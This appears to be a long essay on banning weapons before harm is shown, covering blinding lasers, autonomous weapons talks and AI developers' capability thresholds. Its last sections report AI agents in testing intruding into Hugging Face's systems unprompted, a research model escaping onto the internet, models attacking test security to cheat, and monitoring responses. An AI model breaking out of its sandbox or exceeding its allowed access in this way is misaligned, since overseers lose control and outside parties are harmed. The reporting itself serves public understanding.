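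Governments have been less willing to suspend uranium rounds. In January 2001 the European Parliament asked EU members of NATO to propose a moratorium, citing the precautionary principle, but NATO did not adopt one. Policastro writes that the UN General Assembly has also called for a moratorium, but its resolutions contain no such call. In a 2008 reply to the United Nations, which Policastro quotes, Italy said that no certain data proved a close link between uranium exposure and cancer, but still recommended monitoring the areas where armies had fired the rounds, a position similar to the policy of studying the shell while continuing to use it.

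A government can also restrict some uses of a weapon and allow others. Weir quotes a British Foreign Office document about a 1979 weapons conference, in which officials considered proposing limits on the use of uranium ammunition instead of a ban. They expected considerable difficulty verifying compliance. Checking whether a gunner fired the rounds only at tanks is much harder than checking whether a state still has them.

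Weir regards a voluntary moratorium mainly as a step towards a complete ban. An army that expects a ban to follow has little reason to accept a moratorium or pay for a study, because even reassuring results might not bring its weapon back. A government could reduce this suspicion by announcing in advance which findings would end the restriction. It would also have to decide what happens if the study is late, since delay benefits the army if the restriction expires on a fixed date and benefits the weapon's opponents if it lasts until the results arrive.

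## Bans agreed before a weapon is used, from blinding lasers to autonomous weapons

States have occasionally banned a weapon before it had a record of victims. In 1899, they limited one such ban to five years so that they could then reconsider it.

### Bullets, balloons and the weather

In 1863 Russia developed a bullet that exploded on hitting something hard, which its soldiers could use to blow up ammunition wagons. By 1867 it had a version that also exploded in soft targets, including people. The Russian war minister thought it wrong to fire this bullet at troops, since an ordinary one would put a man out of action anyway. The tsar's government invited other states to renounce it, and they did so in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. Soldiers had fired some explosive bullets in the American Civil War, but the delegates argued from principle rather than from hospital statistics. They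 held that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that needlessly aggravating the wounds of disabled men goes beyond it. Russia was giving up its own invention, though its rivals could soon have copied it.

In 1899, delegates at the Hague peace conference banned dropping explosives from balloons or by similar new methods. They first favoured a permanent ban, but an American officer, Captain William Crozier, persuaded them to limit it to five years. He argued that nobody could steer a balloon, so its bombs would fall on soldiers and civilians alike, but that a better aircraft might one day strike at the decisive point of a battle and save lives by shortening it. If that turned out to be wrong, states could extend the ban.

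The ban had expired by the next conference, in 1907, and engineers had by then built working airships and aeroplanes. The delegates renewed it until the end of a third conference, which never took place because of the First World War. The renewed ban therefore never formally expired, but Germany, France and Russia did not join it, and it applied only in wars where every participant had joined. In 1911 an Italian pilot threw small bombs at Ottoman forces in Libya, and a few years later both sides in the world war bombed cities.

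The third ban dealt with techniques that mostly did not exist. From 1967 to 1972 American aircraft seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail in the hope that rain would wash out North Vietnam's supply routes, though nobody could establish how much extra rain fell. In 1976 the UN General Assembly adopted the Environmental Modification Convention, which forbids its parties to manipulate natural processes as a weapon if the effects would be widespread, long-lasting or severe. Any one of these is enough, whereas Additional Protocol I requires all three. The negotiators' examples included artificial earthquakes and tidal waves. No army has caused either, but this is weak evidence that the convention works, because no army has known how to cause them.

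### What a laser does to an eye

The protocol on blinding lasers is a better test, because armies wanted the weapons and had working prototypes. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject at an international Red Cross conference. The ICRC held four meetings between 1989 and 1991 with eye doctors, psychiatrists, laser engineers, soldiers and lawyers.

Lasers are dangerous to the eye because it focuses their light. If the pupil is 7 mm wide, as it can be at night, and the eye focuses a beam onto a spot 0.02 mm wide, the light is (7 ÷ 0.02)², or about 120,000, times more concentrated at the retina than at the surface of the eye. A beam too weak to hurt the skin can therefore burn the retina or make it bleed. The retina is nerve tissue and does not grow back, and surgeons had no way to repair it. Some lasers emit infrared light, which victims can't see, so they don't blink.

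The experts had almost no war wounds to examine, so they drew on laboratory accidents, animal experiments, eye surgery and research on people who had lost their sight in other ways. They concluded that a portable laser could blind someone permanently from about a kilometre away. An army could not rely on a laser to dazzle people without blinding them, because a beam strong enough to dazzle at one distance might blind at a shorter one. The psychiatrists reported that adults who suddenly go blind often become severely depressed and need long rehabilitation.

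This was strong evidence about what would happen to each victim, since a retina burns the same way in a laboratory as on a battlefield. Estimates of how many soldiers lasers would blind in a war were guesses. The lawyers also disagreed on whether blinding already violated the general rule against unnecessary suffering, so even good medical evidence did not settle the matter. This was one reason the ICRC sought a specific ban.

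### The prototypes and the American change of position

Britain put dazzling lasers on warships during the Falklands War of 1982. In 1991 the United States sent two Stingray lasers, developed for armoured vehicles, to the Gulf but did not use them in combat. The US Army was also developing a laser that a soldier could attach to a rifle. Both American lasers were officially meant to find and disable enemy optical equipment, but a beam that damages a gunsight can also damage the eye behind it. In 1995 the Chinese company Norinco offered a laser called the ZM-87 for sale at arms fairs and advertised that it could injure eyes at up to three kilometres.

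The United States at first opposed a ban. Its forces used thousands of lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and it did not want soldiers accused of war crimes when one of them blinded somebody by accident. American officials also argued that blinding an enemy was better than killing him, the argument Coupland rejected.

In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes, and members of Congress and veterans' groups objected to the programmes. The armed forces also had a selfish reason to reconsider, because American pilots and gunners depend on their eyes and optics, and Norinco's sales effort suggested that enemies would soon be able to buy such weapons. On 1 September the defence secretary, William Perry, announced that the United States would prohibit lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but not its other lasers. The army cancelled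 the rifle-mounted weapon in October, while states were completing the protocol in Vienna. It is hard to say which pressure mattered most, but the narrow wording removed the main American objection.

### What the protocol covers

States adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995 as the fourth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It entered into force in July 1998, and more than 100 states have joined, including the United States in 2009. Article 1 prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, meaning the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses or contact lenses. The ban applies even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions.

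| Situation | Position under the protocol |
|---|---|
| An army fires a laser designed to blind soldiers permanently | Prohibited |
| A company makes such a laser and its government stores it | Not prohibited, though the government may not transfer it |
| An army uses a laser designed to blind only people looking through binoculars or gunsights | Outside the ban |
| A rangefinder blinds someone by accident | Outside the ban, but the army must take feasible precautions, including training |
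| A laser designed to dazzle temporarily blinds someone at close range | Outside the ban, with the same duty of precaution |

The protocol's failure to protect people using binoculars is its oddest gap medically, because they are in more danger than anyone else. A 50 mm lens collects about 50 times as much light as a 7 mm pupil. Negotiators left these people out because armies wanted to keep attacking optical equipment. The protocol also excludes someone who loses one eye, because it defines permanent blindness as vision worse than 20/200 using both eyes. At that level, the victim must stand closer than 20 feet to see what most people see at 200.

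No army is confirmed to have used a prohibited laser in battle. Norinco reportedly stopped making the ZM-87 around 2000. In 1997 a Canadian pilot and an American naval officer reported eye injuries after flying near a Russian merchant ship, but a search of the ship found no laser. In 2018 the United States accused China of shining lasers at American aircraft near Djibouti and slightly injuring two airmen. China denied this. Even if both accusations were true, the lasers may have been dazzlers, which the protocol allows.

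This record is good, but it is hard to attribute to the protocol. No inspectors check compliance, and armies may have lost interest because the weapon did little that a rifle could not. However, several governments had spent money on blinding lasers, and the American army gave up its rifle-mounted one when it was about to go into production. The ICRC now considers the ban part of customary law.

### Why the laser ban lasted and the balloon ban did not

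Several circumstances helped the negotiators in Vienna. Most of them had also existed in 1899, at least for a while.

| Circumstance | Blinding lasers in 1995 | Balloons in 1899 and 1907 |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiators could see what they were banning | Yes, from prototypes and sales brochures | Balloons existed in 1899, but useful aeroplanes did not |
| The ban spared equipment that armies relied on | Yes, including rangefinders and guided bombs | Yes, since armies could still use balloons for observation |
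| Armies gave up little of military value | Yes | Yes in 1899, much less so by 1907 |
| Powerful states feared the weapon themselves | Yes, particularly the United States | Britain joined in 1907 after refusing in 1899, but Germany and France stayed out |
| Better technology would not remove the objection | Yes, since a better laser blinds more reliably | No, since Crozier's objection was that balloons were hard to steer |

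Governments found it easy to give up the weapon in 1899, when it hardly worked. The biggest change by 1907 was in its military value, because it was starting to work. The expiry date made the ban easy to leave, but a permanent ban might have fared little better, because the great powers that wanted bombers could have withdrawn from it.

The last row may matter more for future weapons. Crozier objected to poor steering, a defect that engineers could fix and partly did. He was too hopeful about the effect of better steering, since pilots who could steer went on to kill far more civilians than any balloon had. But states had based their ban on poor steering, so it lost much of its justification when steering improved. The objection to blinding lasers was to the injury itself. Two cases cannot show which of these circumstances a ban requires, but they suggest that having a prototype to examine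 is not enough.

### The case for banning autonomous weapons in advance

An autonomous weapon picks its own targets, so its operator may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, according to the Turkish news channel Anews. Since about 1980, warships have carried autonomous guns that can shoot down incoming missiles, because a crew would react too slowly. The debate is mostly about weapons that search a wide area, especially those that attack people.

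Campaigners want a treaty on autonomous weapons before these "become entrenched in military practice", as three organisations put it in a joint appeal published by Human Rights Watch (2026). The history of bombing from the air supports their case, since most powers accepted a ban on it but several refused the ban eight years later.

Another argument is that a commander can hardly judge whether an attack is proportionate if she doesn't know where it will happen. The ICRC wants states to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently predict, and those that target people. It would restrict the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long they operate. The first ban resembles Crozier's in that better engineering may weaken the case for it by making weapons more predictable. The second rests largely on the belief that a machine should not decide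 to kill a human being, and greater accuracy wouldn't address that objection.

Opponents reply that existing law is enough. Russia's delegate told a meeting in September 2026 that he saw no convincing arguments for "preventive additional restrictions", according to the United Nations' automatic and unofficial transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said that humanitarian law already applied in full, that states should decide for themselves how humans control these weapons, and that the weapons could reduce the harm of war.

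The last claim has some merit. A machine does not panic or take revenge, and because nobody dies if it is shot down, its makers can program it to hold fire until it is more certain of its target. But how many civilians it marks as targets also depends on where an army sends it. Suppose software correctly marks 95% of combatants as targets and wrongly marks 5% of civilians. On a front line where 950 of every 1,000 people are combatants, it would mark about 900 combatants and two or three civilians. In a town where only 50 in 1,000 are combatants, it would mark about 48 combatants and 48 civilians. A weapon that does better than a frightened soldier on the front line could therefore be disastrous in the town. To know whether it reduces harm overall, researchers would need error rates for machines and soldiers in comparable surroundings, which armies do not publish.

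The claim that existing law suffices is stronger against some proposals than others. The ban on indiscriminate weapons already covers autonomous ones, but each state applies it through its own weapons reviews, and software that learns is especially hard to review. At the September meeting, Austria's delegate warned of many different national interpretations. But a ban on machines that target people would clearly be new law, so its supporters have to defend it as new law rather than as a clarification.

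### Evidence from current wars

Much of the public evidence concerns weapons that use some AI but may not be autonomous. According to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), armies have already used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian, adds that Israel and the United States used AI-based targeting for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. If software only proposes targets and a person approves each strike, the weapon is not autonomous. The person may approve targets so quickly that the difference is small, but these strikes are still evidence about hurried human decisions rather than about weapons that act alone.

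Reports of fully autonomous attacks are fewer and weaker. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports activists' claim that drones able to strike independently have been deployed in some conflict zones, but notes that they have not been widely rolled out. The best-known case is from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel reported that a Turkish-made drone, the Kargu-2, had been programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not document anyone killed by the drone acting on its own, and the manufacturer said that an operator must approve each attack.

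In Ukraine, many drones can keep flying towards a target after jamming cuts the radio link, but a pilot has usually chosen the target first. The RBC-Ukraine news report *Росія не зняла заперечень* cites manufacturers who expect a human to keep making the decision to strike, though these companies have an interest in the answer.

Better evidence may be slow to arrive. Video of a drone exploding looks the same whether a pilot or a program picked the target. The proof is in the weapon's software and records, which are either destroyed with it or kept by the army that launched it. Companies may exaggerate what their products can do without a human operator, and an army accused of a crime has reason to say that a person was in control. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in a particular attack.

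The clearest evidence of deadly errors comes from the American Patriot air-defence system, an older and only partly autonomous weapon. During the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system's software had misidentified the Tornado as an enemy missile, and the crew accepted the classification. Investigators could reconstruct what happened because the victims and the users were on the same side. An Iraqi family would probably not have received such an inquiry. The case also shows that a human operator gives little protection if he has only seconds to override the computer.

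### The experts' text of September 2026

CCW parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to write elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group met formally for 30 days over three years. It worked from a draft by its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, and adopted a final report by consensus in early September 2026.

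Most of the rules proposed in the December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), were close to existing law. The draft would prohibit autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with IHL. States would also have to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", for example by limiting a weapon's targets, area and time of operation. The weapon could not significantly change its mission through machine learning unless a human intervened. If engineers changed how it chose targets, lawyers would have to review it again.

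The adopted text kept the requirement of human judgement and control but lost some detail. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for removing references to design and development, ethics, predictability and explainability. RBC-Ukraine reports that the two delegations spent about 15 hours on changes and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified military targets before a strike.

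The text defines autonomous weapons more broadly than the laser protocol defines blinding lasers. In the United Nations transcript of the last session, the chair explains that a system counts as autonomous if it "is capable of" selecting and engaging targets without human intervention. The experts considered definitions based on what a weapon was designed for but did not adopt them. The laser ban depends on design, so a state can keep a laser that happens to blind people. Under the experts' wording, a state could not avoid the definition by saying that a drone's autonomous mode was secondary. But the wording would also cover the guns that defend ships, so it can describe the subject of the rules but could not serve as the scope of a complete ban.

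Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations. The Turkish delegate said that the word "must" in the text only reflected duties that each state already had. With statements like this on record, lawyers will find it hard to present the text as proof of new customary law.

### The October vote and the review conference

By September, 76 states supported negotiating a treaty, including 70 of the 128 CCW parties, a narrow majority. In October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

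Very few governments were willing to oppose negotiations openly in the vote, but that does not mean 163 governments want a binding treaty. RBC-Ukraine, citing The Guardian, reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey favoured a non-binding agreement in November, though none of them had voted against the resolution. It also lists China and Iran, which had abstained, among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

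The CCW review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia immediately objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate, and the conference could not adopt an agenda that day. The talks ran past their deadline until early Saturday, 21 November.

| Participant | What it wanted | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Further expert discussions, with no new binding rules | None given |
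| United States | A non-binding instrument | Five years |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiations on a binding treaty | One year |
| ICRC | A binding treaty with two bans, and restrictions on other autonomous weapons | One year |
| Outcome on 21 November | The experts "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal form | Two years, 2027 and 2028 |

The new mandate goes slightly further than the 2023 one, because the experts must now produce an instrument rather than just elements of one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and the Los Angeles Times quoted the campaigner Beatrice Fihn as complaining that states were putting off the problem for two more years. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately delayed the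 talks, while the American delegation had looked for a compromise. But both countries opposed a binding mandate, and in 2028 any CCW party will again be able to block one.

Most of the circumstances that helped the ban on blinding lasers in 1995 are missing for autonomous weapons. These weapons cause no distinctive injury that a doctor could describe to a conference, since a bullet makes the same wound whether a machine or a soldier fires it. Armies expect them to be very useful, particularly where jamming makes remote control difficult. So far the strongest military powers seem to see more advantage than danger in them. That could change, as it did with lasers, if cheap drones that hunt people spread to armed groups, which the UN human rights office has warned may happen. A ban limited to weapons that target people would most resemble the laser protocol, because it would still allow missile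 defences, but it would also cover some of the weapons that armies at war most want.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW, as states did over cluster munitions, or ask the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto, to start negotiations. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out in Geneva that states can agree a treaty in 15 months, the time the Oslo Process on cluster munitions took from its first conference to the adopted text. Russia, the United States and Israel would probably not join such a treaty, and Ukraine would have to decide whether to accept limits that Russia had refused.

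## How AI developers and regulators set limits before harm is shown

Diplomats have given themselves until 2028 to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons. AI companies release new models every few months, and several have written their own rules for when a model needs stronger protection. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, compares these rules. The common elements include commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities emerge before suitable safeguards exist, to test models in ways that do not underestimate their abilities, and to keep the policies up to date.

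Many of these policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in an AI system at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Because a threshold is based on what a model could do, a company can apply it before the model has hurt anyone.

### The parts of a capability threshold

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to track three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. To be tracked, a danger must be able to kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. There must also be a plausible route to the harm and a way to measure the AI's relevant ability, and the danger must go beyond what tools available in about 2021 made possible. The harm must also be immediate or irreversible. A contaminant like the dust from the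 hypothetical shell might not qualify, because it makes people ill slowly and an army could clean it up.

OpenAI sets two levels for each danger. A model is rated High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger.

| Part | High threshold in biology and chemistry | Critical threshold in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Danger named | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
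| Test | Automated tests, followed if necessary by expert examination or laboratory studies | Automated tests, followed if necessary by expert examination |
| Standard of evidence | "Holistic judgment" of all the evidence | The same |
| Safeguard triggered | Protection against theft of the model, and against misuse before release | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
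| Who decides and revises | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | The same |

OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since users may later find ways to make the same model do more. The company also decides in advance which scores suggest that a model has reached a threshold.

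Whatever the score, the safety group can order more research or conclude that the test was unreliable. This is sensible because automated tests can be wrong, but it also lets the company explain away an inconvenient result. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without them, though the board can reverse the decision. As with national weapons reviews, the organisation that wants the product also judges whether it is acceptable.

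### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

Suppose testers think there is a 40% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. A company that adds safeguards only to models "shown to be dangerous" might want to be 95% sure, so it would release this one with ordinary protection. A company that adds safeguards whenever danger "cannot be ruled out" might add them at any probability above 5%. The second company would protect the public sooner but would also burden many harmless models. These percentages are invented, and the companies' policies describe the standard in words.

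By 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had adopted the more cautious standard in its policy. A model needed stronger safeguards if it had reached a threshold or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, although it had not determined that the model required them. Anthropic explained in its full report that it had ruled out the need for them with its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but could not do so for Opus 4 because the new model did clearly better on key tests.

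The safeguards included programs that check questions and answers for a narrow class of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because the weights form a very large file, this limit would slow a thief down and make the theft easier to catch. Anthropic reported moderate extra computing costs and accepted that the checks would sometimes affect legitimate questions.

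This was close to a provisional restriction, because Anthropic promised to keep testing Opus 4 and said it might remove the safeguards if the model turned out to be below the threshold. But it set no date for that decision in its announcement.

In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on the web, as High capability in biology and chemistry, while acknowledging that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, made the same point to the press. A colleague thought releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI used the same reasoning for GPT-5 the following month.

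Outsiders struggled to check what these classifications achieved. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the tests and safeguards, describes OpenAI's standard for High security as weak and vague, and argues that nobody outside the company could disprove a claim that it had met the standard. A company can therefore get credit for caution without showing how well its precautions work.

Neither company had to give up a product. A false alarm would waste some computing power and annoy some biologists, a much smaller loss than an army suffers when it suspends a type of shell. This makes it easier to justify acting on weak evidence, but it also means these decisions don't show what the companies would do if caution required them to withhold a model.

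### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Soon after Anthropic's decision, researchers began testing whether AI helps novices in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people around Boston with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

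The core sequence was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used AI.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

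Only nine people completed the core sequence, so the difference between the groups means very little. If two more people with AI had finished, their group would have been ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate.

The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks were harder than they expected. With the low success rate they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Someone who initially thought that no effect and a doubling were equally likely should still give the doubling a probability of about 40% after learning that the result was not statistically significant.

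The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. If AI had raised the success rate to 40%, about 31 of the 77 participants should have finished, and it would have been practically impossible for only four to do so. The models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks.

AI may still have helped a little. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on 21 of them. The researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

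The trial is directly relevant to the companies' precautionary decisions because its models included Claude Opus 4 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5. The researchers had turned off the safety programs that block dangerous questions. The results suggest that fears of a dramatic effect on novices were overstated, but don't show that the models were below the thresholds. OpenAI's framework does not define how much help is "meaningful", so people could reasonably disagree about whether a 1.4-fold improvement would count.

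The trial also differed from a real attempt to make a weapon. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials, which made their work easier. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, so more practised users might have got better help.

Computer-based tests produced more worrying results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices used several AI models for up to 13 hours to work on biology problems that required no laboratory work. They improved substantially, and some groups could match or exceed experts. One explanation for the difference is that laboratory work requires manual skill and experience that are hard to learn from a chatbot. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube the most useful single resource.

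Bad advice was another reason. In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis of the conversations from the trial. They found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, for example by recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Models from 2026 gave more accurate answers. Accurate advice does not guarantee success in the lab, but the improvement makes the trial less reassuring about newer models. A company that wanted to relax its safeguards would need a larger trial with its current model.

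### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

Testers can often measure cyber ability more directly than the ability to help make a biological weapon, because they can let a model attack real software on an isolated computer without hurting anyone. OpenAI's evidence on its model GPT-6 Astra therefore improved quickly in the summer of 2026.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert judgement and test results from the previous few days. It tightened security, began monitoring Astra's work as an agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools), and paused internal work on the model where that work did not yet meet the stricter requirements.

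Twenty-five days later the company was sure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, the model found and used two previously unreported flaws. In separate work led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

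These demonstrations are much stronger evidence than a benchmark score because they closely match the danger the threshold describes. OpenAI could get this evidence without waiting for a criminal to attack a hospital with the model. OpenAI chose the experiments and reported them itself, but the result is more credible because the company had a commercial interest in finding the model below the threshold.

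OpenAI's April 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. But the framework described only the High standard in detail and left the Critical one for a later update. OpenAI wrote new controls during August and allowed work that met them to continue. The company can argue that it had specified safeguards and so no longer needed to halt. A critic can answer that OpenAI wrote the standard while already working on the model that the standard was supposed to restrict.

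OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company released Astra on 3 September with stronger protections. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. In tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 20 attempts about 83% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts access.

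The precautions also affect honest users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards may stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. Security researchers may be affected more, because they need the same skills as attackers. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports the company's claim that its researchers used the model to find 81 serious new flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had begun releasing fixes. Keeping such a model from everyone would have left those flaws open for longer, and decisions about restricting it should take that into account.

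### Intrusions by agents in testing and training

The biology trial was about whether people could misuse AI. But in July 2026, during a test of cyber skills called ExploitGym, OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the breach to an unreleased OpenAI model other than Astra.

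Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. This real intrusion is strong evidence that agents can leave their assigned task and get past the barriers around a test, though one incident does not show how often this happens. The agents needed no human attacker, so the low success rate of novices in a laboratory does not make the intrusion less worrying.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately paused its most advanced models in research systems where they could run code or use tools with internet access. The company also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns through trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

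OpenAI had previously monitored the work it considered most dangerous, but not every test or training run in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all such runs with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

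OpenAI also built a test based on the intrusion. Models were given very hard tasks and could try to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a simulation may not include the opportunities a model finds elsewhere, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

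Another agent escaped on 20 September, 23 days after the large training run restarted. The agent, a research model in training, gained limited access to the internet through a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that finds websites' addresses. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

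The September escape shows that the stricter controls still had gaps. OpenAI's response suggests that it was willing to accept a costly delay, at least for a short time. The company had released ChatGPT agent on schedule in 2025 with extra safeguards, but after the intrusions it interrupted the work. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor it had planned to release in October.

### How developers revise their limits

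A company can change its own policy much faster than states can amend a treaty, and needs nobody's consent. OpenAI's framework calls for a review at least once a year. Fortune (2025) reported that an earlier version ruled out releasing any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. The April 2025 version allowed the release of more dangerous models if safeguards reduced the risk enough.

The revision also allowed OpenAI to lower its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly. OpenAI promised to remain more protective than the competitor. Experts disagreed about the revision. The clause has some logic, since safeguards on one model achieve less if an equally dangerous one is available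 without them. But if every company had such a clause, one careless developer could cause all the others to relax their standards.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy included a pledge to pause development of a model if it could not provide adequate safeguards. The company then rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge for cases where it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that stopping alone would do little good if less careful developers carried on. The new version also introduced public risk reports and a roadmap for future safeguards. Like the governments that left the treaties on mines and cluster munitions, Anthropic changed its commitment because of what its rivals might do, not because it had found that the danger was smaller.

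Anthropic could have relaxed a safeguard because of better evidence if a larger biology trial had shown that Opus 4 gave novices no useful help, since it had reserved the right to remove the stricter protections. OpenAI's decision to restart training in August was different, because the company had strengthened its controls while its estimate of Astra's cyber ability had gone up.

Developers also have weak incentives to look for evidence that would let them relax a safeguard. New models replace old ones within months, so by the time a careful study is finished, few people may still care how dangerous the old model was. Keeping unnecessary safeguards on an obsolete model does little harm. But if developers carry them over to each new model without fresh tests, a temporary precaution can become permanent even though no one decided that it should.

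OpenAI has begun to involve outsiders in these judgements. On 16 November 2026 it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' behaviour, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. This partly answers the complaint that outsiders cannot check the company's claims, although OpenAI still makes the final decision.

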